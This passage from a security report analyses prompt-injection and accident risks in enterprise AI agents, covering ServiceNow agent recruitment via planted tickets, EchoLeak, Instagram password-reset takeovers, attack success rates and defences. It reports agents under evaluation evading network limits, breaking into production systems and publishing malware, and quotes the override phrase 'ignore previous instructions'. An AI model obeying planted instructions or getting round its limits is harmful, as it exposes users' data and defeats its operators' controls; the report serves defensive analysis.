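Other researchers have found the same weakness outside ServiceNow. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harmless search agent that cannot unlock a front door but can ask a smart-lock agent to do it. The paper reports that text planted in a search result was enough to make the search agent pass on that request.

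The second agent may have no way of knowing that the request came from an attacker. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agent treats the request as approved because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of a prompt's sender. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains how this happens in coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Their software ranks a user's request above text from a file, but when one agent delegates a task, the software presents the task to the next agent as a user's message. An instruction from a file can therefore gain a user's authority when one agent passes it to another. ServiceNow's software may format its messages differently, but Costello's result is consistent with a similar problem.

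Limits on a task can disappear in the same way. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the finance agent pays. The payment service can check the finance agent's credentials but can't detect that an email caused the payment.

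*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes requiring that every agent's authority be traceable to a grant from a human. That would not have been enough in AppOmni's test, because all the authority came from a human administrator. The record would also need to include what the administrator had asked for. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties delegated authority to a purpose in this way, and uses software outside the model to check each email, upload or new delegation before it happens.

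### How the same settings could cause an accident

Employees who mean no harm also write instructions in tickets. Suppose Omar reports a broken laptop and writes, "Same fault as Maria's, please copy her details here." A technician would copy only the description of the fault, but an agent with an administrator's permissions might copy the whole ticket. Omar could then read Maria's explanation that she needs a special keyboard after surgery.

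The Orchestrator can also choose the wrong agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in his advice to customers, *AI Agent tools*, that the Orchestrator considers a tool's name and description when deciding whether and how to use it. For example, one agent might "tidy tickets" by sorting them, while another "cleans up tickets" by closing them. If a manager who wants 40 open tickets sorted before a meeting asks for them to be cleaned up, the Orchestrator could choose the second agent, which would close them all.

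Testing the request beforehand might not reveal the problem, because ServiceNow tells customers that repeated runs may give different results. It also advises against putting more than 15 tools and agents in one use case. The second agent may not catch the mistake, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents often checked less than a single agent did.

ServiceNow's protections against runaway agents mainly detect repetition. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, one stops an agent that has repeated the same job on the same record five times in 15 minutes. Another detects repeated activity across at least 25 records, but by default it only gives a warning. An agent that closed 40 tickets once each would probably trigger neither.

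Omar and the manager are invented, but ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that giving an agent all of its user's roles may increase the risk of "privilege escalation and accidental data exposure".

### Is it a flaw, a misconfiguration or an attack?

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the system was working as intended. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks, crediting him with the finding, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello partly agrees. He told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. But he objects to those defaults and thinks agents should be unable to communicate until a customer turns the feature on.

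AppOmni benefits if customers are worried, because it has a product, AgentGuard, that protects Now Assist agents from prompt injection. AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard on November 19, 2025, and Costello's article also promotes it. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour Costello had found, so AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason to question how urgent it says the problem is, but not the finding itself.

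The default settings alone may not have been enough for the attack. They let the agents find each other, but the attack also required the agents' tools to run without human approval, and AppOmni does not establish that this was the default for the tools it used.

What people call the problem affects who has to deal with it:

| Description | Who fixes it | Who is told | Who is mainly responsible |
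|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | ServiceNow, by changing its software | Customers and the public, usually through a numbered vulnerability notice | ServiceNow |
| Misconfiguration | Each customer, by changing its settings | Customers, through documentation and email | The customer |
| Attack | The customer's security staff, who contain the damage and look for the attacker | Possibly regulators and the people whose data leaked | The attacker, but possibly also the customer or ServiceNow |

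These descriptions can all apply at once. Someone can attack a badly configured system, and the supplier may have chosen the configuration. Legal responsibility would depend on the contract and the law that applies.

ServiceNow treated another of AppOmni's findings as a flaw. The flaw, called BodySnatcher, let someone without a ServiceNow account impersonate any user whose email address they knew and run agents as that user. AppOmni reported it on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

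CyberScoop covered both findings in one article, but they are different problems, and fixing the login flaw behind BodySnatcher does not prevent the ticket attack. In BodySnatcher, the software misidentified the agent's user. In the ticket attack, it correctly identified the administrator but let someone else's text direct the agent.

It is reasonable for ServiceNow to leave the settings to customers, who know which of their agents need to work together, but customers can't make that choice if they don't know the feature exists. AppOmni says that even most administrators are unaware of the components behind it. Costello's proposal to keep the feature off by default would protect companies that don't need it and might otherwise notice nothing until someone misused it. Companies that do need it would soon notice that their agents couldn't cooperate, and could turn it on.

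### What the recommended settings cost

AppOmni recommends supervised execution, in which a person must approve each of the agent's actions, for tools that can read, create, change or delete records, or send email. Under this setting, the administrator in the test could have noticed that an agent asked to categorise one ticket was trying to copy another.

If a company's agents handle 1,000 tickets a day and each needs a 30-second approval, staff will spend more than eight hours a day on approvals. Requiring approval only for tickets that involve a change or an email, say, 100 of them, would cut that to 50 minutes. The agents would then read information unsupervised, but someone would still see the attempt to copy it.

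Costello acknowledges that putting a person in the loop undercuts hands-off automation, which is much of what ServiceNow is selling. According to IT Pro's *ServiceNow wants agents working in every corner of your business*, agents in the company's early tests resolved 91% of employee service cases without reassignment or human intervention. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* that Paul Fipps, a ServiceNow executive, has said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check.

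A related setting makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if even one of them does. It is off by default, and AppOmni advises customers to keep it off.

Separate teams limit which agents can work together. If the company with 12 agents divides them into four teams of three, the number of possible hand-offs falls from 132 to 24. If the two agents in AppOmni's test had been on different teams, the first could not have recruited the second. The Orchestrator would also have fewer wrong agents to choose from when handling an honest request. But a job that needs agents from two teams may stop until a person passes it on, and administrators have to reconsider the teams whenever they add an agent. An attacker could still use anything the agents within one team can do.

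Companies can narrow an agent's duties by limiting its permissions or removing tools, and removing an unnecessary tool has little downside. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026), a secondhand account of an interview with ServiceNow's chief technology officer, reports that the company's own testers persuaded a personnel agent to change employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to change pay, but it had access to a function that could.

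Role masking limits an agent to the roles that the user holds and that are also on an approved list, as ServiceNow's *role masking* explains. If an administrator has 30 roles but only two are on the list, the agent gets at most those two. This could have stopped the agents from making someone an administrator. It might not have stopped the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs permission to read and update them.

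If the list is too short, legitimate jobs fail. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that a workflow won't run unless the user has access to every restricted component assigned to it, even those the job doesn't need. An administrator can avoid these failures by giving the agent its own account with higher permissions. Role masking doesn't apply to that account, so the agent may have more access than the people who use it.

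### What ServiceNow has changed since

In its December 2025 release, ServiceNow made role masking a required setting for agents that run with their user's permissions, according to Chen. Administrators with the right access can still override it by selecting "allow all roles", as ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains. After AppOmni reported BodySnatcher, ServiceNow also removed the Record Management agent it had supplied, although a customer could build one with similar abilities.

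A 2026 release changed the default so that nobody can start an agent on a newly activated system until an administrator grants access. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in to this restriction. The new default would not have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to start the agent.

The default that Costello criticised seems to be unchanged. AdExchanger reported in early 2026 that communication between agents was still on by default, and ServiceNow does not appear to have announced a change since.

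ServiceNow has meanwhile added protective products. In April 2026 it demonstrated a tool that alerts an administrator to a prompt injection, shows which systems the attack could affect and disables the agent, according to TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*. In October it announced AI Passport, a signed credential that sets out what an agent may do and who is accountable for it. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer service agent was allowed to issue refunds of less than $25. The system allowed an $18 refund and rejected one for $40.

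ServiceNow designed the passport's limits to carry over when one agent passes work to another. If they do, a passport that allowed only categorising would have stopped the Record Management agent from copying the ticket. But the customer would first have to set that limit, and a customer that doesn't know its agents can recruit each other may not see the need.

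## What the cases share and where the two risks differ

AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow was a test, but attackers used Meta's support assistant to reset passwords and take over real accounts. The table compares all seven cases. The Copilot row covers the fault with labelled emails, because ordinary oversharing has no single date or victim.

| Case | What set it off | Intended? | Whose permissions | Who could see the data | Real harm | How it came to light |
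|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and labelled mail | A coding fault | No | The user's | The user, who had written the emails | Probably little | Customers reported it |
| Asana's connector | A coding fault | No | A connector user's | Other customers' staff | None known | Asana found it after almost five weeks |
| Meta's agent | Wrong advice that an employee followed | No | The employee's | Unauthorised Meta staff | Two hours' exposure, no known misuse | Not public |
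| EchoLeak | A planted email | Yes, in a demonstration | The victim's | An outsider | None known | Aim Labs' research |
| ConfusedPilot | A planted document | Yes, in an experiment | The victim's | Nobody new, but the victim got false answers | None known | University research |
| Instagram | Requests to reset other people's passwords | Yes | The assistant's | The attackers | Up to 20,225 people's accounts | Meta found it after six weeks |
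| ServiceNow | A planted ticket | Yes, in a test | An administrator's | The user who filed the ticket | None known | AppOmni's research |

In these cases, the harm came through software that a company had connected on purpose, without anyone having to steal a password or break into a server first. The software usually had valid permission for what it did. Asana's connector and Instagram's reset tool are partial exceptions, because each failed to carry out a check properly.

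All three accidents happened in real use, while three of the four attacks were demonstrations. Seven cases are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

### Average failures and worst-case failures

An accident happens when ordinary work produces an input that the system handles badly. Let p(x) be the share of ordinary requests that consist of input x, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The accident rate is an average over all inputs:

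accident rate = sum of p(x) × f(x)

An attacker chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how rarely that input turns up in ordinary work. What matters is the worst input the attacker can find and send:

attacker's best success rate = highest f(x)

Suppose an odd phrase makes an assistant reveal a salary file 90% of the time, but only one in a million ordinary requests contains the phrase. It then adds less than one in a million to the rate of accidental leaks. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests has only about a 1% chance of including the phrase. If the test finds no leaks, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of ordinary requests cause one, but someone who knows the phrase can still get the file 90% of the time.

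An attacker who doesn't know the phrase can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 100 gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). After about 460 attempts, the chance is 99%.

Repeating the same attack may gain less than this calculation suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five attacks on an agent that used a 2024 Claude model. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. At least one of the five must therefore have been much less likely to succeed than the average.

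An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the same model, practicing on some tasks and testing on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments where the testers had not practiced.

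Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Anthropic reports that a fixed set of attacks from earlier competitions succeeded against its Fable 5.1 model 0.1% of the time on the first try and 1.0% within 15 tries. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each.

| Fable 5.1 in the coding scenarios | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
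|---|---|---|
| Without software that detects injections | 57% | 38 of 40 |
| With the detection software | 13% | 36 of 40 |

The detection software stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more scenarios, so a company that looked only at the first column would wrongly think the problem was mostly solved.

These results probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios, and a company might notice 200 attempts. Without the detection software, all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 withstood every attack it handled itself. But a customer's agent uses both models, so the attacker only has to get the request passed to the weaker one.

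Attackers can also practise outside the target company's systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too. An attacker could therefore fail hundreds of times on a privately rented model, and the target company's logs would record only the attempt that worked.

Accidents can also happen in quick succession. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $3 each. A low accident rate therefore doesn't guarantee small losses, because software can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

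### How often accidents and attacks happen

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how often companies' AI assistants cause accidents or suffer attacks. The annual breach reports come closest, but they measure slightly different things.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five of 602 organisations had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications. All 602 had already had a data breach of some kind, which Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) dates to between March 2025 and February 2026. The figure therefore applies to organisations that have been breached, not to companies in general.

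IBM adds that 92% of the organisations with attacks on AI lacked proper access controls for it. This is limited evidence that missing controls explain the attacks, because only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so most of the others lacked them too. The more useful finding is that the attacks often had familiar causes, such as badly configured cloud services and vulnerable applications.

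The best figures on accidents concern employees who paste company data into outside AI services. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) ranks the use of unapproved AI tools third among non-malicious activities related to data leaks. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) reports that this activity's share had grown fourfold in a year and that employees submitted source code more often than any other type of data.

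Verizon's announcement says 45% of employees use unapproved AI. As quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider, however, the report counts 45% as regular users of AI "authorized or not", so the share using unapproved tools may be lower. Neither definition covers a company's own assistant showing files to the wrong colleague, as in Brenda's case.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages in every million. Website operators had placed four fifths of them on their own sites. Many wanted to protect their content or identify AI visitors, and the most common instruction was to return random numbers. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between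 0.2% and 1.1%.

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would therefore meet an injection about once every four months. If it followed 1% of them, it would follow one roughly every 34 years. But a serious attacker would put the injection where a particular company's agent was likely to look, or send it by email.

Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions to keep AI away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

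Both searches relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and neither covered private mail. Even if they had, they would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, because its instructions seemed to be addressed to its human reader. The searches are good evidence that crude injections are common enough to find and rarely dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about skilled attacks on a chosen company.

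Some prompt injections come from established businesses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending visiting agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

### Whether criminals still prefer phishing

In March 2026, Anthropic told NIST that most attackers still made more money from phishing or ransomware than they would from attacking AI agents. It expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data. It described the threats as "largely theoretical" and said its list of them came from research, not observed incidents.

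Criminals were already using prompt injection that month. According to Help Net Security, Google's security company Mandiant responded to break-ins linked to the group TeamPCP, which used injections against AI coding assistants and security scanners. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the group also altered the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to programmers. This closely resembles retrieval poisoning, except that the group planted the false text in a public source rather than in a company's own files.

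More attacks followed, including the Instagram takeovers, which began in April. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

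These events support Anthropic's forecast that attacks would increase. They don't show that attacking agents has become more profitable than phishing, because none of the accounts compares criminals' earnings from the two. TeamPCP also stole credentials, so it is hard to say how much the injections added. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, but its data came from 2025, which is too early to test the forecast.

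Anthropic's phrase "largely theoretical" was probably already too strong in March. IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection attacks at $5.89 million, based on breaches that happened before then. That is about 18% above the average for all breaches in the study, although the attacks may have hit larger companies or coincided with other failures.

### What the counts miss or exaggerate

Many of these figures, including those from Syskit's survey, come from companies that sell protection, and they may make the problem seem more urgent than it is. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how Codewall, which sells automated security testing, found an SQL injection flaw in the consulting firm's assistant. The flaw gave Codewall access to a database with 46.5 million chat messages and could also have let an attacker rewrite the assistant's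 instructions.

McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day, and outside investigators found no evidence that anyone without authorisation had accessed client data. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the flaw was probably serious but criticised Codewall for blurring the difference between having access to data and taking it. EchoLeak likewise made data accessible but is not known to have been used to steal any.

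Incident databases do not always record that difference. In April 2026 researchers reported prompt injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Aviatrix, the flaws could have let attackers take customer data, and both companies had since fixed them. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), a machine-written entry, classifies them as an actual incident on the grounds that someone had exploited them in practice. If only the researchers had done so, counting such entries as real attacks would overstate the number of attacks.

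Accidents inside a company are more likely to go uncounted. An employee who sees a colleague's salary in an assistant's answer may not mention it, and the employer has little reason to publish it. Outside research firms can't easily find such leaks, because they have no access to the company's files.

Even leaks to outsiders can escape notice. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy passwords. Outsiders later opened the addresses and used the passwords. Dragos knew this only because it had made those secrets traceable, so a company that pasted in a real contract would have had no such warning.

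Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of attacks relative to accidents. But successful attacks can go unnoticed too. An EchoLeak victim, for example, would have seen little sign of the attack. The true ratio is unknown, so a company can't safely base the split of its security budget on published cases.

### What counts as a breach in data protection law

The difference between accidents and attacks matters less in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". An organisation must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must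 normally also tell the people affected.

If a fault makes an AI assistant show one employee a list of 2,000 colleagues' sick leave, that can be a breach just as much as if an attacker steals the list. Intent matters when the company assesses the risk. An employee who reports the mistake and deletes the list is less dangerous than a thief, so the company might not have to notify the people on it, though it almost certainly would after a theft.

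When regulators set a fine, they also consider whether the organisation itself broke the law intentionally or through negligence. If it carelessly left the sick-leave list open to all staff, a criminal's theft of the list would not excuse the carelessness.

The Asana and Meta agent incidents could both count as personal data breaches under the GDPR if they exposed personal data that it covers. The Copilot fault is less likely to count, because the users could see only emails they had written. A demonstration on a researcher's own test data is not a personal data breach, even if the flaw is serious. The law also doesn't cover failures that involve no personal data, such as the accounting agent's $50,000 bill or a false sales report.

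### One risk category or two

OpenAI treats accidents and attacks together in its guide for companies. It tells companies to ask what would limit the harm "if the agent is mistaken or manipulated", and it lists both prompt injection and runaway execution among the problems to test for. This makes sense for limits on what an agent can do, because a refund limit like the one ServiceNow demonstrated works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed instructions in a planted email.

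A test that Help Net Security describes also supports putting accidents and attacks in one category. Mandiant's testers told a company's coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it access to an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and the assistant copied sensitive code to that account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination without restricting which accounts the assistant could use. An employee who entered the wrong account by mistake could have caused a similar leak. If one team handled accidents and another handled attacks, each might assume the other was responsible for restricting the accounts.

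The best argument for keeping two categories is that a company has to measure them differently. Suppose it is choosing between two agents. The first makes two serious mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary tasks, but skilled testers can't manipulate it. The second makes one serious mistake in 10,000, but the testers manipulate it in nine out of ten attempts. The second agent would score better if the company measured only ordinary work, but it would be a bad choice for reading mail from strangers.

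The two risks also differ over time. With 5,000 tasks a week, the second agent would make about 26 serious mistakes a year, and the company could estimate what they would cost. It can't estimate attacks the same way, because their number depends on who wants its data and how hard they try. A repaired software fault usually stays repaired, but an attacker can look for a way around the repair, as ReLeak showed.

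Like Anthropic, some respondents to NIST wanted a clearer category for agents that do harm without an attacker. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argues that behavioural safety should be a separate security domain, because a technically secure agent can still do great harm. The organisation builds a credentialing system for agents, so it could benefit from such a rule, but the Meta case shows that an uncompromised agent can cause a serious exposure.

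However, dividing the risks by intent does not fully solve the measurement problem, because an agent can search for weaknesses even when no attacker is involved. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review by OWASP, a software security organisation, of incidents from the third quarter of 2026. Two of the three incidents it highlights came from AI agents that developers were testing. In one, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic agent published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials exposed by one of them to enter a security company's systems.

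No outsider directed these agents, so both incidents count as operational failures. But the agents kept looking for ways around their limits, as an attacker would, and testing them on a sample of ordinary requests would have revealed little about what they might find. Both incidents happened during evaluations, some of which may have encouraged such behavior more than office work would. Still, a company that gives an agent a difficult goal and many tools should test it against determined attempts to get around its limits, even if no outsider can send it a message.

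One category is therefore reasonable for permissions and breach reporting, because the same access or exposure matters whatever the cause. In testing, companies need to measure separately how often the agent fails in ordinary work and how often it fails when someone, or the agent itself, is looking for a weakness.

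## Which controls would have stopped which case

Some controls work against both accidents and attacks, while others work against only one. The table shows how common controls would have affected the seven cases. "Prevents" means the control would have stopped the harm if it had worked as designed, and "limits" means it would have made the harm smaller or less likely. Copilot has two rows because ordinary oversharing and the fault with labelled mail need different remedies.

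| Case | Narrower permissions | Access check at retrieval | Classifier or injection training | Limits on outgoing data | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, overshared files | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Copilot, labelled mail | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Asana's connector | Limits, at most | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
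| Meta's agent | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits |
| EchoLeak | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Prevents | Limits |
| ConfusedPilot | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| Instagram | Prevents | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Limits |
| ServiceNow | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Classifiers that try to detect injections and training that teaches models to resist them share a column because both get the same mark in each row. Logging has no column because it would be marked "limits" in every row.

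### Reasons for the marks

Narrower permissions help in more rows than any other control. They would have kept Brenda from finding the layoff plan, and they reduce what an attacker can steal with an email like EchoLeak's. In ConfusedPilot, restricting who can add files stops Eve only if her job doesn't involve writing sales reports. Instagram's assistant could not have given away accounts if it had been unable to send reset links to new addresses. If Meta's agent had been unable to post, the engineer would have decided whether to post the bad answer, and might have posted it anyway. In ServiceNow's case, a shorter list of roles could have stopped the agents from creating a new administrator, but probably not from copying a ticket.

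An access check at retrieval would have prevented only the Asana fault. In most of the other cases, the person whose permissions the software checked was entitled to the data. ServiceNow's software correctly established that the administrator could read both tickets, but the agent was about to copy one person's information into a ticket that was open to someone with no right to see that information. Checking the people who would receive the output, as Bhatt and colleagues propose for email, would have worked better.

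Limits on outgoing data would have stopped EchoLeak only if they also covered services that forward requests, as Teams did. The equivalent limit for Instagram is to send reset links only to the address already on the account. In ServiceNow's case, such limits could have blocked the version of the attack that emailed data out, but not the one that copied it into another ticket. They would not have stopped ConfusedPilot, where the harm was a false answer to an employee.

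How well human approval works depends on what the approver can see. An administrator who had to approve each step could have noticed an agent copying the wrong ticket. Meta's engineer could have held back the forum post, but only if they recognised that the advice was wrong. When Copilot reads an overshared file, there is no unusual action to approve.

Logging helps once an incident has begun, mainly by shortening it or helping to establish what happened. It could have made a large difference at Instagram, where the attacks ran for about six weeks. OpenAI advises companies to record who started a task, which agent carried it out, what it did and where, who approved it and what changed. Investigators can then distinguish attempts that a control blocked from those that succeeded. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel the access tokens it has already passed to other services,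 so staff need to be able to revoke those tokens as well as stop the agent.

None of the controls in the table would have helped with the labelled mail. Microsoft already had a control for that purpose, but it had a bug. Microsoft could have found the problem before customers did only by testing that control, for example by sending a labelled message and asking Copilot about it.

### How well classifiers and training work

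A classifier screens far more honest messages than attacks. Li and colleagues point out that even a low rate of false alarms then makes most alarms false. The classifier in the EchoLeak example blocked about 500 honest emails a day. If it also caught five real attacks a day, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Staff could not investigate every alarm, and discarding every flagged email would disrupt their work.

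Tests also show this drawback. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research on PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags. Against one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time because it had lost the data it needed.

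In the same research, a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology studied how to train a model to resist injections. Developers usually run automated attack tools against an agent, collect the attacks that work and train the agent on them. The team ran two such tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The 40 test tasks were deliberately hard to defend, because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained model.

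| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks where the tool succeeded | 69% | 33% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst result | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

In three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. They think the tools reuse one successful trick with new wording, so the model trains against thousands of versions of a few attacks. The test is small, but it gives companies a reason to ask a supplier how many different techniques it trained against, because the total number of successful attacks may be a poor measure of the defence.

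The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. With no attack, the agent completed 65% of tasks, compared with 62% before training, so the protection did not make it overcautious.

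Checking each action against the request could also prevent some accidents, an exception to the "nothing" marks in the table. At Meta, for instance, it might have stopped the agent from posting on the forum.

### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That means 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded, compared with 0.05% and 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests are comparable, the success rate fell by 80% for direct attacks but only by about a quarter for indirect attacks, the kind used in EchoLeak.

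A failure rate of 2.87% can still be a serious problem, because attackers can easily send many emails. At that rate, if assistants read 50 varied malicious emails, the chance that at least one worked would be about 77%. The chance would probably be lower if the emails were identical.

Some Anthropic system cards include results for repeated attempts. The table lists GPT-6 Sol alongside two Claude models, starting with the figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6.

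| Model and test | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | No figure | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, fixed set of older attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injections | 2.87% | No figure |

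Every attempt against Opus 4.6 failed in one environment, but in another, attempts usually succeeded eventually. So a company should look for figures from the kind of work its agent will do rather than rely on an average across environments.

The success rate of an attack also depends on the attacker. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports from the June card for Fable 5 that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's later test of Fable 5.1, 57% of attempts succeeded without detection software, all of them against Opus 4.8 as its stand-in. Both tests included attacks on Opus 4.8, so a stronger attacker or different scenarios probably explain most of the difference between 2.09% and 57%.

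That weakness may persist in the newest version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's November 2026 card, reports that Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cybersecurity safeguards require it. Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI saw resistance decline while preparing its GPT-6.2 models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

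Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them. Classifiers and training are still worth having, because they stop most crude attempts and make skilled ones harder. But a company that relies on them alone should expect some attacks to get through.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the harm the agent can then do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it can read private data, is exposed to attackers' text and has a way to send data out. EchoLeak involved all three.

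ServiceNow's agents also had all three, though the way for data to get out is easy to overlook. In the main attack, the data never left the company's system, but the attacker could read it in a ticket.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on the same idea but covers harmful actions as well as theft. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

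- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta says an agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. An agent that summarises strangers' web pages and posts the results could satisfy the rule if it had no access to private data. An agent that updates salaries could satisfy it by reading only records entered by trusted staff.

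The Instagram assistant had all three properties. It took messages from anyone, had access to account recovery and could start a password reset. The rule would have required a reliable check before each reset. Meta's software was supposed to make that check but didn't, so including a check in the design is not enough unless someone also tests that it works.

A company also has to apply the rule to agents that work together and to memory shared between sessions. If an agent that reads outside text can call another that changes private records, the pair has all three properties, although neither has more than two on its own. Similarly, if an agent reads a malicious page and saves a note about it, a later session should treat the note as untrustworthy, even though it comes from the agent's own storage.

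Neither rule would have stopped ConfusedPilot. Eve's document only had to reach the model, and Bob received a false answer without any data leaving or any record changing. Removing Copilot's access to the web would not have protected him.

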